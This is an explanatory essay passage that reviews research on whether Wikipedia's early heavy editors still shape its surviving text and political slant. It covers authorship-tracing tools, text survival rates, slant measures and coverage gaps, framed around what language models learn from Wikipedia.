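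Early editors of a particular article also tend to become less active. *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (2014) examines articles with more than 1,800 edits and over six years of history, numbering each article's editors in order of arrival and tracking how often each one returns. Most return less often over time. In three examples, with low, medium and high levels of controversy, the ratio of editors to edits stayed roughly constant, so new editors kept arriving as earlier ones became less active. A slant could still survive if just one or two determined editors stayed to defend it.

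A direct test would be to list the heaviest editors of 2001 to 2003, remove the bots, and count how many were still among the heaviest in 2010 and 2025. The public edit histories contain all the data needed. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Matei and colleagues report that count.

### Heavy editors are different from the first day

Arriving early would matter most if people became heavy editors gradually, by building up experience and status that newcomers lacked. *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, a 2009 study of the English Wikipedia by Katherine Panciera, Aaron Halfaker and Loren Terveen, tested this idea by comparing people who went on to edit heavily with people who did not. It found that the future heavy editors were already doing significantly more on their first day. They typically started intensely, slowed down a little, and then stayed fairly active.

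This result supports the idea that committed editors stay for a long time, as a supereditor from 2002 would have to do to keep their position. But if becoming a supereditor depends mostly on a person's enthusiasm on arrival, each year's newcomers will include some future supereditors, who can replace the older ones as they leave. A wiki could therefore stay unequal indefinitely even as its most active editors change.

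Panciera and colleagues' finding that some people are naturally keener editors than others also fits poorly with the simulation, in which every agent follows the same rule. Yun and colleagues treat this shared rule as a strength, because the model produces inequality without assuming such differences. If those differences are large, they could account for much of the inequality that the model attributes to accumulated habit. However, first-day activity doesn't depend only on personality. Somebody might edit a lot on the first day because their first few edits survived, or because they had already edited without an account.

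### Edits are not opinions

Yun and colleagues repeated their Gini calculations with bytes and found that the amounts people added and removed were also very unequal. But they didn't measure viewpoints or surviving text, and their totals for added text include paragraphs that someone deleted a minute later.

Matei and colleagues measured the quality of articles but not their slant. They found that, after Wikipedia's early years, quality rose very slightly more when more of the elite kept their position. An automated system scored quality from features such as length, references and headings, so a long, well-referenced article could score highly even if it was thoroughly one-sided.

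Yun and colleagues came closest to studying viewpoints in their 2015 paper, which simulates agents with made-up opinions editing an article. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1, and so does the article, which starts at 1. An edit moves the article's opinion a fraction 0.1/L of the way toward the agent's, where L is the article's length. An agent with an opinion of 0 therefore moves the article from 1 to 0.9 if L is 1, but only to 0.99 if L is 10.

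If real articles worked like this, early editors would have a considerable advantage, because each later edit to a longer article would change its stance less. The advantage wouldn't necessarily last. If the article's length stayed at 10, a hundred edits by people with an opinion of 0 would bring its stance down to about 0.37. Yun and colleagues assumed this rule rather than observing it. They did observe that the typical size of an edit doesn't grow as an article gets longer. But even a small edit can change an article's stance a lot, for instance by replacing "terrorist" with "activist" in the first sentence.

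The simulation produced a forecast that later data can check. Taha Yasseri of the Oxford Internet Institute, who wasn't an author of the study, told *Physics* that it implied growing inequality, with fewer and fewer editors in an ever more dominant role. This has been half right on the English Wikipedia, where Reeves and colleagues' figures show that the top 1 percent's share has grown but the monthly Gini has not. These figures don't show whether the dominant editors are the same people as before.

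### Rules can outlast the people who wrote them

Early editors might still influence Wikipedia through its rules, even if they stopped editing long ago. Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo studied the network of Wikipedia's norms in 2016. According to an account of their work quoted by the blog New Savanna (2016), about 100 users had created the core norms, and the community had since grown to about 30,000. DeDeo told Gizmodo that Wikipedia obeys the "iron law of oligarchy". The sociologist Robert Michels proposed this law in 1911 after studying political parties. He argued that even democratic organisations end up controlled by a few leaders, whose interests drift away from everyone else's.

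*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, a 2013 study of the English Wikipedia by Halfaker and three colleagues, gives more direct evidence that the rules had hardened. As the site became popular, its editors adopted stricter quality control and software tools for rejecting bad edits quickly, which also drove away well-meaning newcomers. The written rules also became harder to change, especially for newer editors, so they had less say over the rules than people who had arrived before the rules settled.

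Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated the parts of the Wikipedia study they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, now called Fandom. In 2018 they reported that, as on Wikipedia, rejecting newcomers' edits was associated with losing newcomers, and norms became more entrenched over time. Shaw and Hill had already found support for the iron law of oligarchy in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, a study of 683 wikis in which oligarchy increased as the number of contributors grew. The evidence that rules became entrenched is therefore better than the evidence that people did, partly because other researchers have checked it.

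It is much less clear that entrenched rules would preserve the early editors' opinions. A rule can affect which subjects Wikipedia covers. Requiring substantial published coverage works against a singer like Fati Mariko, whoever is editing. To the extent that early editors wrote that rule, they helped create the gap without having heard of her. But the neutrality policy is also an old rule, and if editors follow it, it makes an early slant easier to remove. Editors may also come to read the same wording differently, so even an unchanged rule may not have its intended effect.

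## Tracing whose words are still in the articles

A model learns from the text that survives in the articles, not from edit counts, so the third link in the claim depends on who wrote that text. Researchers can work this out from the edit histories, but it is difficult.

### How WikiWho finds a word's first author

The obvious method compares each version of an article with the one before and credits every new word to whoever saved the change, so someone who restores a deleted paragraph gets credit for writing it. An editor who spent all day undoing vandalism would wrongly appear to be one of Wikipedia's main authors.

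Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, introduced an algorithm that avoids this by keeping a record of everything that has ever been in the article. It takes the versions in order, oldest first, and Flöck (2016), in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*, explains what it does with each one:

1. It splits the version into paragraphs. If a paragraph is identical to one in any earlier version, all its words keep their original authors.
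2. It splits the other paragraphs into sentences and looks for each sentence in all the earlier versions. The words of a matching sentence also keep their authors.
3. It compares the words left over with the unmatched words of the version immediately before. Words that match keep their authors, and the rest count as new.

Here is how that works on a toy article with four versions:

| Version | Text | What WikiWho does |
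|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann, 2002) | The rebels seized the town. Many people fled. | Credits all eight words to Ann |
| 2 (Ben, 2005) | The militants seized the town. Many people fled. | Credits "militants" to Ben and leaves the rest with Ann |
| 3 (Cat, 2010) | The militants seized the town. | Records that Cat deleted three of Ann's words |
| 4 (Dev, 2015) | The militants briefly seized the town. Many people fled. | Recognises Ann's old sentence, and credits only "briefly" to Dev |

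Ann wrote seven of the nine surviving words (78 percent), and Ben and Dev wrote one each, although Ben's is the word people are most likely to argue about. Comparing only neighbouring versions would have credited Ann and Dev with four words each. WikiWho also counts punctuation, which the table ignores.

Matching whole paragraphs and sentences also helps credit common phrases to the right editor. In Flöck's example, one editor writes "A theory is" before a statement, and another editor later writes the same words before a different statement. A program that searched the history for short strings of words might credit both uses of the phrase to the first editor.

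The method probably gives early authors too little credit when a later editor restores their text with changes. If Dev had restored the sentence as "Many people fled north", Dev would get credit for all four words under the steps Flöck gives, because the sentence no longer matches Ann's exactly and version 3 contains none of its words.

*TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) reports that WikiWho credited 95 percent of words to the right author in tests, compared with about 50 percent for an older system, Wikitrust. An error rate of 5 percent could matter a great deal for a group of editors who wrote 3 percent of Wikipedia, though it would hardly matter for a group who wrote half.

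### How much text survives

Flöck and colleagues ran WikiWho on the English Wikipedia's history through October 2016, leaving out redirects and deleted articles. Their dataset, TokTrack, contains all 13.5 billion tokens that editors had added to 5.3 million articles. It lists the version in which each token first appeared and every version in which someone deleted or restored it. About 7.75 billion tokens, or 57 percent, were still in the articles.

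Text added later was more likely to still be present in October 2016. The surviving share rose almost in a straight line from the earliest months to the latest, as expected, since older text has had longer to go out of date. The main exception is October 2002, when editors added an unusual amount of text and an unusually high share of it lasted. Flöck and colleagues don't explain this spike. The likely cause is a bot that was then turning US census data into tens of thousands of articles about towns, which would mean that some of the most durable text from Wikipedia's early years consists of population figures.

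They also measured what share of new text lasted 48 hours, because deletion becomes much less likely after that. The share fell from 2001 until 2007, then levelled off and rose slightly. In the 1,000 most-revised articles, it fell further and recovered less. Early editors' text was therefore more likely to survive its first two days, but this didn't protect it from gradual deletion over the next fifteen years.

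Registered editors have added over 80 percent of the lasting text in most months since 2007, as measured by the 48-hour test. Flöck and colleagues also say that a small group of registered editors wrote the vast majority of lasting text, but they don't report the group's size, its exact share, or when its members joined. Their findings are decent support for the idea that heavy editors write much of what survives, but don't support the idea that early heavy editors do.

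A few people can also write most of a single disputed article. Flöck describes this happening to the article on Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. A handful of very active editors in two opposing camps wrote most of the text, while many neutral editors stayed away. Gamergate began in 2014, so editors didn't need to have been active in 2002 to gain this much influence over the article.

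Even if all the early text had survived, it would be a small part of the encyclopedia, because there was so little of it. Aaltonen and Seiler (2015), in *Cumulative Growth in User-Generated Content Production*, tracked 1,310 English Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire, a subject one might expect the first editors to have covered. Only 155 of the articles existed by the end of 2003, averaging about 3,600 characters. By 2009 all 1,310 existed, averaging about 8,500. The total grew from roughly 560,000 characters to 11.2 million, so the early text could have been only about 5 percent of the 2009 total even if nobody had deleted any of it.

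The limit isn't much higher for the oldest articles. The median length in 2002 was 1,385 characters, and the median article from that year had grown by 15,100 characters by 2009, so the original text would be roughly 8 percent of a typical one. These limits apply only to text written early, not to everything by the people who wrote it, since some of them presumably kept writing for years.

### When a reworded sentence counts as surviving

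Survival rates also depend on how much rewording one allows. Joubert (2026), in *WPTokens*, followed whole sentences through the history of the French Wikipedia up to April 2026. Editors had added 64.7 million sentences, of which 60.6 percent were still present. A reworded sentence counts as the same one if

d = 1 − 2M / (|a| + |b|)

is no more than 0.5, where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the old and new wording in characters, and M is the number of characters that match.

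Suppose someone changes "The election was fair" to "The election was not fair". The lengths are 21 and 25, M is 21, and d is 0.09, so the program counts the sentence as surviving, although it now means the opposite. The program also compares each version only with the one before, so after enough small edits a "surviving" sentence might contain none of its first author's words. Joubert has not yet checked the limit of 0.5 against human judgements.

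Joubert also left out reverts and the edits they undid, which together were 9 percent of revisions. The 60.6 percent therefore excludes most sentences that vandals added and other people promptly removed, and it would be lower with them included. But if an editor deletes a sentence and somebody later types it back in, Joubert's program counts one deleted sentence and one new one, which lowers the rate. TokTrack's 57 percent is similar, but it is for words instead of sentences, covers a different language and end year, and includes reverted text, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Neither figure is specific to early editors.

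### Whose words people read

The best figures on how much of the text heavy editors wrote are two decades old, and they give more weight to words that more people read. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) gave an editor one credit for each word they had added every time someone viewed the article with that word in it. If a word was deleted and then restored by a revert, credit for later views went to the editor who first added it, not the one who reverted.

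Between September 2002 and October 2006, the 0.1 percent of editors with the most edits, about 4,200 people, earned 44 percent of the credits, and their share was growing. The top 10 percent earned 86 percent. Heavy editors look much more like authors here than in the article on George W. Bush, where the person with the most surviving words had edited only once.

But edit counts were a poor guide to exactly who the main authors were. At least 20 of the 50 most frequent editors were bots, compared with only two of the top 50 by credits. Of the ten people with the most credits, nine had made well over 10,000 edits, but only three were among the 50 most frequent editors. The top ten together earned just 2.6 percent of the credits, so no individual dominated.

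For the claim about language models, the result has several problems:

- A snapshot normally contains each article once, however popular it is. A word in an article about an obscure moth appears in the training text as often as a word in an article about a president, unless the developers deliberately repeat some articles.
- The credits include views of text that somebody later deleted.
- Priedhorsky and colleagues ranked people by their edits up to late 2006, so the 4,200 could include many who had joined in 2005.
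- Unregistered editors earned about a quarter of all credits, and it is unclear whether the 44 percent takes them into account. If it doesn't, the top group's share of everything would be about 32 percent.

Priedhorsky and colleagues also counted an edit as a revert only if it restored an earlier version exactly. Flöck and colleagues later found that about half of all revisions only partly undo an earlier one. Some people must therefore have received credit for words they had only restored.

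### Whether early text attracts more text

Early text might matter more than its length suggests if it influences what other people write afterwards. This would be path dependence within an article. Aaltonen and Seiler tested one version of the idea, which is that longer articles attract more editors. They chose the Roman Empire because knowledge of it changes little from year to year, so that few edits would be reactions to news. After removing bots, reverts and obvious vandalism, they estimated

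E_jt = βL_jt + θ_j + ψ_t + ε_jt

E_jt is the number of people who edited article j in week t, and L_jt is the article's length at the start of that week, in units of 10,000 characters. θ_j allows for some articles always being more popular than others, ψ_t allows for Wikipedia's overall growth, and ε_jt is whatever remains. So β measures whether an article gets more editors than usual once it has become longer.

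The estimated β of 0.204 means that an article that is 10,000 characters longer gets about one more editor every five weeks. That is a large effect, since the average article had only about one editor every four or five weeks. In a simulation based on this estimate, articles would have been 45 percent shorter after eight years if length had not attracted editors.

A subject might become more popular, which would bring both more text and more editors. Aaltonen and Seiler's most convincing evidence against this explanation comes from text that editors had deleted. If popularity were the cause, articles that had been heavily edited in the past should get more editing now, whether or not the earlier text was still there. But after they accounted for an article's current length, the total amount of past editing made no significant difference.

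Hinnosaar et al. (2019), in *Externalities in Knowledge Production*, addressed the worry with an experiment. In August 2014 they randomly selected half of the articles on 60 medium-sized Spanish cities in the French, German, Italian and Dutch Wikipedias. They gave each selected article a photo and about 2,000 characters of text, mostly translated from the Spanish and English editions. A single editor deleted all the Dutch additions within 24 hours, so the main results cover the other three languages.

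Four years later, the articles they had added to were still longer by about the same 2,000 characters. Without the added text, these articles were an estimated 4.5 percent longer than the rest, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.1 percent shorter to 14.1 percent longer. Hinnosaar and colleagues therefore found no clear sign that the additions had made the articles grow faster.

The two studies agree more closely on the short term. For the first two years, the additions attracted about 0.12 extra editors per article per month, compared with the roughly 0.18 that Aaltonen and Seiler's β implies for that amount of text. Most of the extra edits only altered the added text, and the effect had disappeared by the third year.

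Both results could be right, because the conditions were very different. Aaltonen and Seiler's data run from 2002 to 2009, when many obvious things were still unwritten and Wikipedia was gaining editors for most of the period. By 2014 it was a mature site, and articles about cities follow a fairly standard plan. Hinnosaar and colleagues also suggest that when regular editors expand an article, others may take it as a sign that the topic deserves more attention. Text from outsiders might not have that effect. Aaltonen and Seiler's β may also still include some effect of popularity. It fell to 0.130 when they gave each article its own time trend, although the difference was not statistically significant.

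If early articles did snowball, the extra growth would dilute their first authors' words. Suppose somebody wrote 2,000 characters in 2002, all of which survive. Those characters make up 20 percent of an article that has grown to 10,000. Without the snowball, the article would be 45 percent shorter, at 5,500 characters, and they would make up 36 percent of it. With the snowball, the early author would instead have influenced coverage, because the subjects that people happened to start on first would end up with longer articles.

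The experiment suggests that early text may last simply because nobody gets round to removing it. This is more plausible for a paragraph about a Spanish city than for one about a war. Even so, one Dutch editor removed around 60,000 characters from articles on Spanish cities in a day.

### What makes a sentence last

*Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia* (Zhang, 2025) provides evidence from a more contentious subject, climate change. The study covers 76,525 sentences from 537 English Wikipedia articles related to the subject, up to December 2021. Zhang used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients go before an event such as falling ill. Here the event is a sentence's next revision. The results are hazard ratios, where 1.2 would mean that editors revise one kind of sentence at a 20 percent higher rate than another.

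| The sentence's latest edit | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| By an unregistered editor | An ordinary registered editor | 1.647 |
| By someone whom Wikipedia later blocked | An ordinary registered editor | 1.317 |
| By an administrator or another editor with special rights | An ordinary registered editor | 0.935 |
| Part of a back-and-forth between two editors | An editor new to the sentence | 1.39 |
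| After one more earlier revision | One fewer | 0.979 |

Editors with special rights had their wording revised at a rate only 6.5 percent lower than ordinary editors did, an advantage too small to fix an article's text for twenty years. Having an account at all mattered much more than having special rights.

The last row of the table means that sentences gradually settle. After ten more revisions, the rate would fall to about 81 percent of what it was (0.979¹⁰). This favours whoever wrote the version that stood when people stopped arguing, who may not have written the first one.

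Zhang's results also give little reason to think that the oldest sentences are the safest from revision. In 26 of the 516 articles in this part of the analysis, edits to newer sentences were significantly more likely to be revised. In 31 they were significantly less likely, and the rest showed no significant difference.

The study leaves out sentences that nobody ever revised, which are the most durable. If early editors wrote a disproportionate number of them, Zhang's figures would not show it. A revision can also be anything from a corrected comma to a complete rewrite, so a high revision rate does not necessarily mean that the original words are gone.

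### The share that early editors wrote

None of these studies reports the number that the claim most needs, which is the share of the text in a recent snapshot that the early heavy editors wrote. A researcher could calculate it like this:

1. Choose a snapshot and run WikiWho on every article's history up to that date.
2. Discard punctuation, link code and the words that bots added.
3. Group the editors by the year of their first edit. Rank those who had arrived by the end of 2003 by the number of edits they had made by then, not by their lifetime totals.
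4. Add up each group's surviving words and divide by the total.

The researcher should separate the words that the early supereditors wrote by 2003 from those they wrote afterwards. Somebody who joined in 2002 may have done most of their writing in 2012, in which case their influence comes from continuing to edit rather than from having been first. The researcher should also look at disputed articles separately, because a group that wrote 2 percent of the words in the encyclopedia could still have written a third of the article on a border conflict.

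This project is feasible. TokTrack took about 25 days to compute, but it links every token to a version and every version to an editor, so most of the work for October 2016 is done. A much faster version of WikiWho could now process a newer snapshot. According to its documentation on Rust Digger, an index of software, it can process about 1.3 million pages of the German Wiktionary in two minutes. Wikipedia would take longer, since its articles presumably have much longer histories than dictionary entries.

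The calculation would miss any influence that doesn't depend on exact wording. If an early editor divided an article about a president into "Achievements" and "Scandals", later editors might replace every sentence but keep the division, and WikiWho would credit the early editor with two words. Some evidence suggests that structure lasts longer than prose. Joubert found that 79.9 percent of section headings ever added to the French Wikipedia were still there, a higher share than for any other type of content, though many are probably standard ones like "References". Repeating the calculation with Joubert's looser definition of survival would catch some sentences that later editors reworded, but not an outline whose sentences had all been replaced.

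It would also miss the text that early editors kept out. TokTrack records deletions, so a researcher could use it to count the words that early heavy editors removed and nobody restored. But that count would leave out people who never edited an article because they expected a fight.

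## Testing whether later editing removes a slant

Later editors can correct a slant without deleting the sentences that carry it, by adding the other side's arguments or changing one loaded word. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from English Wikipedia articles about US politics. Over the first ten years these articles became much more balanced on average, but mainly because people wrote new articles. The most slanted group of early articles still had more than half of its original slant eight years later.

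### Scoring slant by the phrases politicians use

In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu used a method that two other economists, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, had developed for newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro identified 1,000 phrases that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of the US Congress. Democrats were more likely to say "war in Iraq", "civil rights" and "trade deficit", while Republicans were more likely to say "economic growth", "illegal immigration" and "border security".

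Each phrase p gets a weight b_p, which is negative for a Democratic phrase and positive for a Republican one. If f_p is the fraction of an article's coded phrases that are phrase p, then the article's slant is

slant = Σ(b_p · f_p) / Σ(b_p²)

Greenstein and Zhu shifted the original scale so that an article with no coded phrases scores 0, and capped the weights of the 18 most extreme phrases. In their later data, scores run from about −0.6 (Democratic) to 0.6 (Republican). They use "bias" for the size of the slant regardless of direction, so two articles at −0.3 and 0.3 have an average slant of 0 but an average bias of 0.3.

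The score misses a lot:

- It covered only 28,382 of the 70,668 articles in the sample, because the other 60 percent contained none of the phrases in January 2011.
- About two-fifths of the articles with a score contained just one coded phrase. Because f_p is a fraction, an article that uses "civil rights" once scores the same as one that uses it fifty times and uses no other coded phrase.
- It ignores context. An article that quotes a Republican phrase in order to attack it still moves toward the Republican end.
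- It can confuse a subject with a slant, since it is hard to write about the civil rights movement without saying "civil rights".
- A score of 0 means an even balance between the vocabularies of two American parties, whereas Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks for balance in proportion to reliable sources.

It also can't detect a slant unrelated to party vocabulary, such as the more negative tone toward right-leaning public figures that David Rozado reported in 2024.

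### Old articles changed slowly

Greenstein and Zhu scored up to ten versions of each article, spread across its history. The average slant of the versions from each year went from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. That looks like a rapid correction, but an article nobody edited in 2003 doesn't appear in the 2003 average at all. It is more informative to follow the articles created in one year as they age:

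| Year created | Slant in first year | Third year | Sixth year | Eighth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| 2003 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2004 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.05 | – |
| 2005 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 | – |

The articles from 2002 still had a slant of −0.29 in their ninth year, 55 percent of their initial slant. The slant of those from 2003 fell by almost half by the third year and then stopped changing.

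Greenstein and Zhu conclude that the overall average moved because newer articles had the opposite slant. The table doesn't quite support "opposite", because articles created from 2004 onward also leaned very slightly Democratic on average. More accurately, nearly neutral articles diluted the slanted ones. If nine articles at −0.04 join one at −0.50, the average becomes −0.09 even if no one edits the first article.

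This kind of dilution is only a partial remedy for a language model. A balanced new article about farm subsidies makes the training text more balanced as a whole, but it doesn't correct the slant in an old article about trade unions.

Individual articles rarely switched from one party's slant to the other's. Greenstein and Zhu compared the earliest and latest versions they had of each article. Of the 4,335 that began strongly Democratic, 67 percent were still strongly Democratic at the end, and about 5 percent leaned Republican. Of the 1,493 that began strongly Republican, 57 percent were still strongly Republican.

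*Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2012), a longer paper on the same data, reports that 68 percent of articles had no change in slant. That figure overstates the stability because it includes 38,891 articles with no coded phrases at the start or the end. Among the 12,902 articles with a measurable slant both times, about 57 percent were unchanged and 9 percent switched sides.

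Existing articles also contributed more to the shift than Greenstein and Zhu's summary suggests. Over 54,000 articles began with no coded phrases, often because they were very short. As they grew, 10,755 came to lean Republican and only 4,679 came to lean Democratic. So the collection moved toward the middle partly because people expanded old articles, though they seldom reversed an existing slant.

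### The slant of 2002 may have come from a bot

An average of −0.53 is suspiciously extreme on a scale that ends at about −0.6. It would make sense if thousands of articles each contained the same strongly Democratic phrase and almost no other partisan phrases.

The census bot of October 2002 could have produced that. Its articles about American towns shared stock sentences, including some about race and poverty, so one coded phrase in the template would have slanted all of them. Greenstein and Zhu have 3,276 scored versions from 2002, compared with 290 from 2001 and 960 from 2003. When they gave more weight to articles with more revisions, the average for 2002 moved from −0.53 to −0.15, so the more heavily revised articles had much less of the slant.

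They don't discuss the bot or list the phrases responsible, so this is a guess. If it is right, the largest early slant anyone has measured on Wikipedia came mostly from the wording of a census template, and it lasted because few people rewrite articles about small towns. The Democratic lean of 2003, which was a third as large, would then be better evidence of what human editors were doing.

### More editors helped, but less concentrated editing did not

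In the longer paper, Greenstein and Zhu also tested "Linus's law", a saying among programmers that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If the law applies to slant, articles with more editors should be less biased, and they were. One standard deviation more contributors was associated with 18 percent less bias. Among articles with the same number of contributors, one standard deviation more revisions was associated with 12 percent more bias, which they think may reflect edit wars.

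They then tested whether bias depended on how concentrated the editing was, using the Herfindahl index, which economists normally use for monopolies. It adds up the squares of everyone's share of the edits:

H = Σ(s_i²)

H is 1 if one person makes all the edits and 0.2 if five people each make a fifth of them. If the five make 1, 1, 1, 2 and 95 percent of the edits, H is 0.90.

Articles whose editing was one standard deviation less concentrated (lower H) had about 6 percent more bias. This counts against the simpler idea that an article will be one-sided if a handful of people wrote most of it. But the effect is small, and the analysis doesn't separate people who arrived in 2002 from people who arrived in 2009, so it doesn't test the influence of early supereditors.

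Most articles never attract as many editors as Linus's law requires. Half of all the revisions went to 3.3 percent of the articles, and the least edited 72 percent received a tenth of the revisions. Models train on these rarely edited articles too, although readers spend most of their time on pages that many people have corrected.

### How many revisions it takes

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with the expert-written *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on the same political subjects, using the June 2012 version of each encyclopedia. Matching articles by subject helps with the problem of slanted subjects.

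| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Average bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Average length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Average bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Wikipedia was twice as biased as Britannica per article but half as biased per word. The measures differ because a longer article has more chances to include a coded phrase, and this study counts an article without one as having zero bias. About 73 percent of the Wikipedia articles had a coded phrase, compared with 34 percent of Britannica's. Dividing the average bias by those shares gives roughly 0.19 for Wikipedia and 0.21 for Britannica, so there was hardly any difference among articles that had a coded phrase.

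After adjusting for article length, Greenstein and Zhu still found Wikipedia about 0.023 more biased than Britannica. They also estimated that doubling an article's revisions lowers its bias by about 0.01. At that rate, closing the gap would take between two and three doublings, or roughly five times as many revisions. The average article in the sample already had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors, so it would need nearly 10,000. The most revised article had 44,880, but few came close to that.

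An article's age was still related to its bias after accounting for its length and number of revisions. Articles created in 2002 were the most biased, and the newest were the least. Heavy revision brought even old articles close to Britannica's level of bias, so early slant can be removed, but most articles aren't revised that much.

To check that their results didn't depend on phrases with no partisan alternative, such as "Saddam Hussein", Greenstein and Zhu had a copy editor review all 1,000 phrases. The editor found substitutes for 638 of them, such as "estate tax" for "death tax". Using only those 638 phrases didn't change the conclusions.

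### Partisans leave more than they mellow

A group of editors can become more moderate because its partisans soften their views or because they are replaced. *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, a 2021 study by Greenstein, Grace Gu and Zhu, separates the two by following individual contributors to articles about US politics. Between 80 and 90 percent of the moderation in content came from changes in who took part, as biased contributors did less of the editing. The rest came from contributors moderating their own views. Encountering extreme contributors from the other side seems to have encouraged both changes.

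The claim about early editors requires opinionated people to stay for decades, but this evidence suggests they are the most likely to leave. There are exceptions, though, and one very persistent partisan might have more influence than many who gave up.

The study also found that people tend to edit articles that slant against their own views. That would help correct a slant, as long as both sides have enough editors.

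Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied what happens when people from both political camps edit the same article. They gave 605,359 editors a political score from −1 to 1, based on how much text each had added to articles about American liberalism or American conservatism. They measured how politically mixed each article's editors were by taking the variance of their scores. The variance would be 1 if half of the editors were at −1 and half at 1, and 0 if they all had the same score.

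Articles with more mixed groups of editors were of higher quality. On political subjects, an increase of one full unit of variance multiplied the odds of being in a higher quality class by 18.57. But the variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size multiplies the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12. For articles on social issues and science, the same increase multiplies the odds by about 1.03.

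Like Matei and colleagues, Shi and colleagues measured quality, not slant. Their program assigned articles to the correct one of Wikipedia's six quality classes 63 percent of the time.

The political scores are also doubtful because they depend on which articles people edit, not on what they write. Someone who spends years adding criticism to articles about conservatism would count as a conservative. If people prefer to edit articles that slant against them, this could happen often. Two small surveys gave some support for the scores, which correlated weakly with party affiliation (0.35 among 28 Americans) and self-described ideology (0.25 among 41 Americans).

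The discussions behind the articles may be more useful evidence. Mixed groups argued more, but about fewer topics and less abusively, and they cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Some editors told Shi and colleagues that they had tried on their own to correct articles that like-minded groups maintained. They described much nastier fights, which often ended with a ban.

### The conditions for dilution

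A simple calculation brings these findings together. Suppose an article starts with slant s₀, and, much as in Yun and colleagues' simulation, each later edit that touches its framing moves it a small fraction a of the way toward that editor's own view. If the later editors' average view is v, then after n edits the expected slant is

s_n = v + (1 − a)^n · (s₀ − v)

Here is what that gives for an article that starts at −0.5 when a is 1 percent:

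| Later edits | Share of them reverted | Later editors' average view | Final slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0 | −0.45 |
| 100 | None | 0 | −0.18 |
| 1,000 | None | 0 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | None | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 90% | 0 | −0.45 |

After enough edits, an article's slant no longer depends on its first version and instead reflects the average view of its later editors. So an early slant disappears only if many people later edit the article, their views differ enough to balance out, and their changes aren't reverted. Many edits normally require many visitors. A thousand editors who agree with the first author will leave the slant in place, and one person who reverts nine out of ten changes can reduce the effect of a hundred edits to that of ten.

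Famous articles on the English Wikipedia often meet these conditions, but articles about minor politicians usually don't, and neither do most articles in editions run by only a few people.

The calculation also shows that a later group of editors can replace an early slant with its own, so the outcomes aren't limited to later editing removing the slant or early editors staying in control.

### Fringe topics moved a long way

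English Wikipedia articles on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories are the clearest case of a large change. Steinsson (2024), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, graded such articles over time on a scale from presenting the fringe view as normal to actively debunking it. Many early articles leaned toward presenting it as normal. Over time they moved toward debunking it, and they now often call it false or pseudoscientific in Wikipedia's own voice.

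Wikipedia kept its neutrality policy, but editors had always disagreed about what it meant. Some thought a neutral article on homeopathy should present the views of both believers and sceptics, and others thought it should follow mainstream science and describe homeopathy as ineffective. The second group won several early disputes. Steinsson argues that the losers then became demotivated and left, or were banned, while the winners stayed. This made the next dispute easier for the winners, and their stricter reading of the policy gradually became the accepted one.

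Early wording and early editors did not fix the viewpoint of these articles. The original authors were friendly toward fringe ideas, but the articles lost that slant, and many of the editors who defended it left. The articles moved to the position that the opposing editors already held, rather than having the slant diluted by a balanced crowd.

The outcome was good for readers who want to know whether homeopathy works. On a question where the evidence is less one-sided, the same process would produce an article that reflects the views of whichever side persisted longer. The process also gives early disputes a lasting influence, even though the early text didn't survive.

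### An early framing that held

Heather Ford's book *Writing the Revolution* (2022) describes a case with the opposite result. Ford followed the English Wikipedia article on the 2011 Egyptian revolution for about a decade. An editor called The Egyptian Liberal started the article on 25 January 2011, as the first protests were beginning. Other editors joined within hours, and they renamed the article from "protests" to "revolution" after President Hosni Mubarak resigned in February.

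In Ford's account, editors settled in those first weeks on framing the events as a popular revolution, and that framing lasted. Later events gave people reasons to reconsider it. The army removed Egypt's first freely elected president in 2013, and one could describe 2011 as a change of leader that left the generals in charge.

The framing persisted even though this article had huge numbers of visitors and editors, so traffic alone doesn't guarantee that a framing will be revised. One possible explanation, based on the calculation above, is that most of the later editors shared the original view. They were also working from 2011 news reports that used the word "revolution", and Wikipedia's policy is that editors should follow their sources. A framing could persist for these reasons without any individual defending it.

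One article can't show how common this is. The people who framed it were early to the article, but they wrote ten years after Wikipedia began. The case is evidence for path dependence within an article, but it isn't evidence about the supereditors of 2002.

### Coverage gaps are harder to correct

A missing article is harder to fix than a slanted one because there is no page to attract people who want to correct it. Somebody has to know that the subject is missing, find enough published sources, and write the whole article.

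About 20 percent of the English Wikipedia's biographies were about women in 2024, up from around 15 percent in late 2014. The older biographies keep the overall share below the share among new ones. If the total number of biographies grew by half over that time, about 30 percent of the new ones must have been about women. Even if half of all future biographies are about women, the total will have to grow by another 80 percent before women's share reaches a third.

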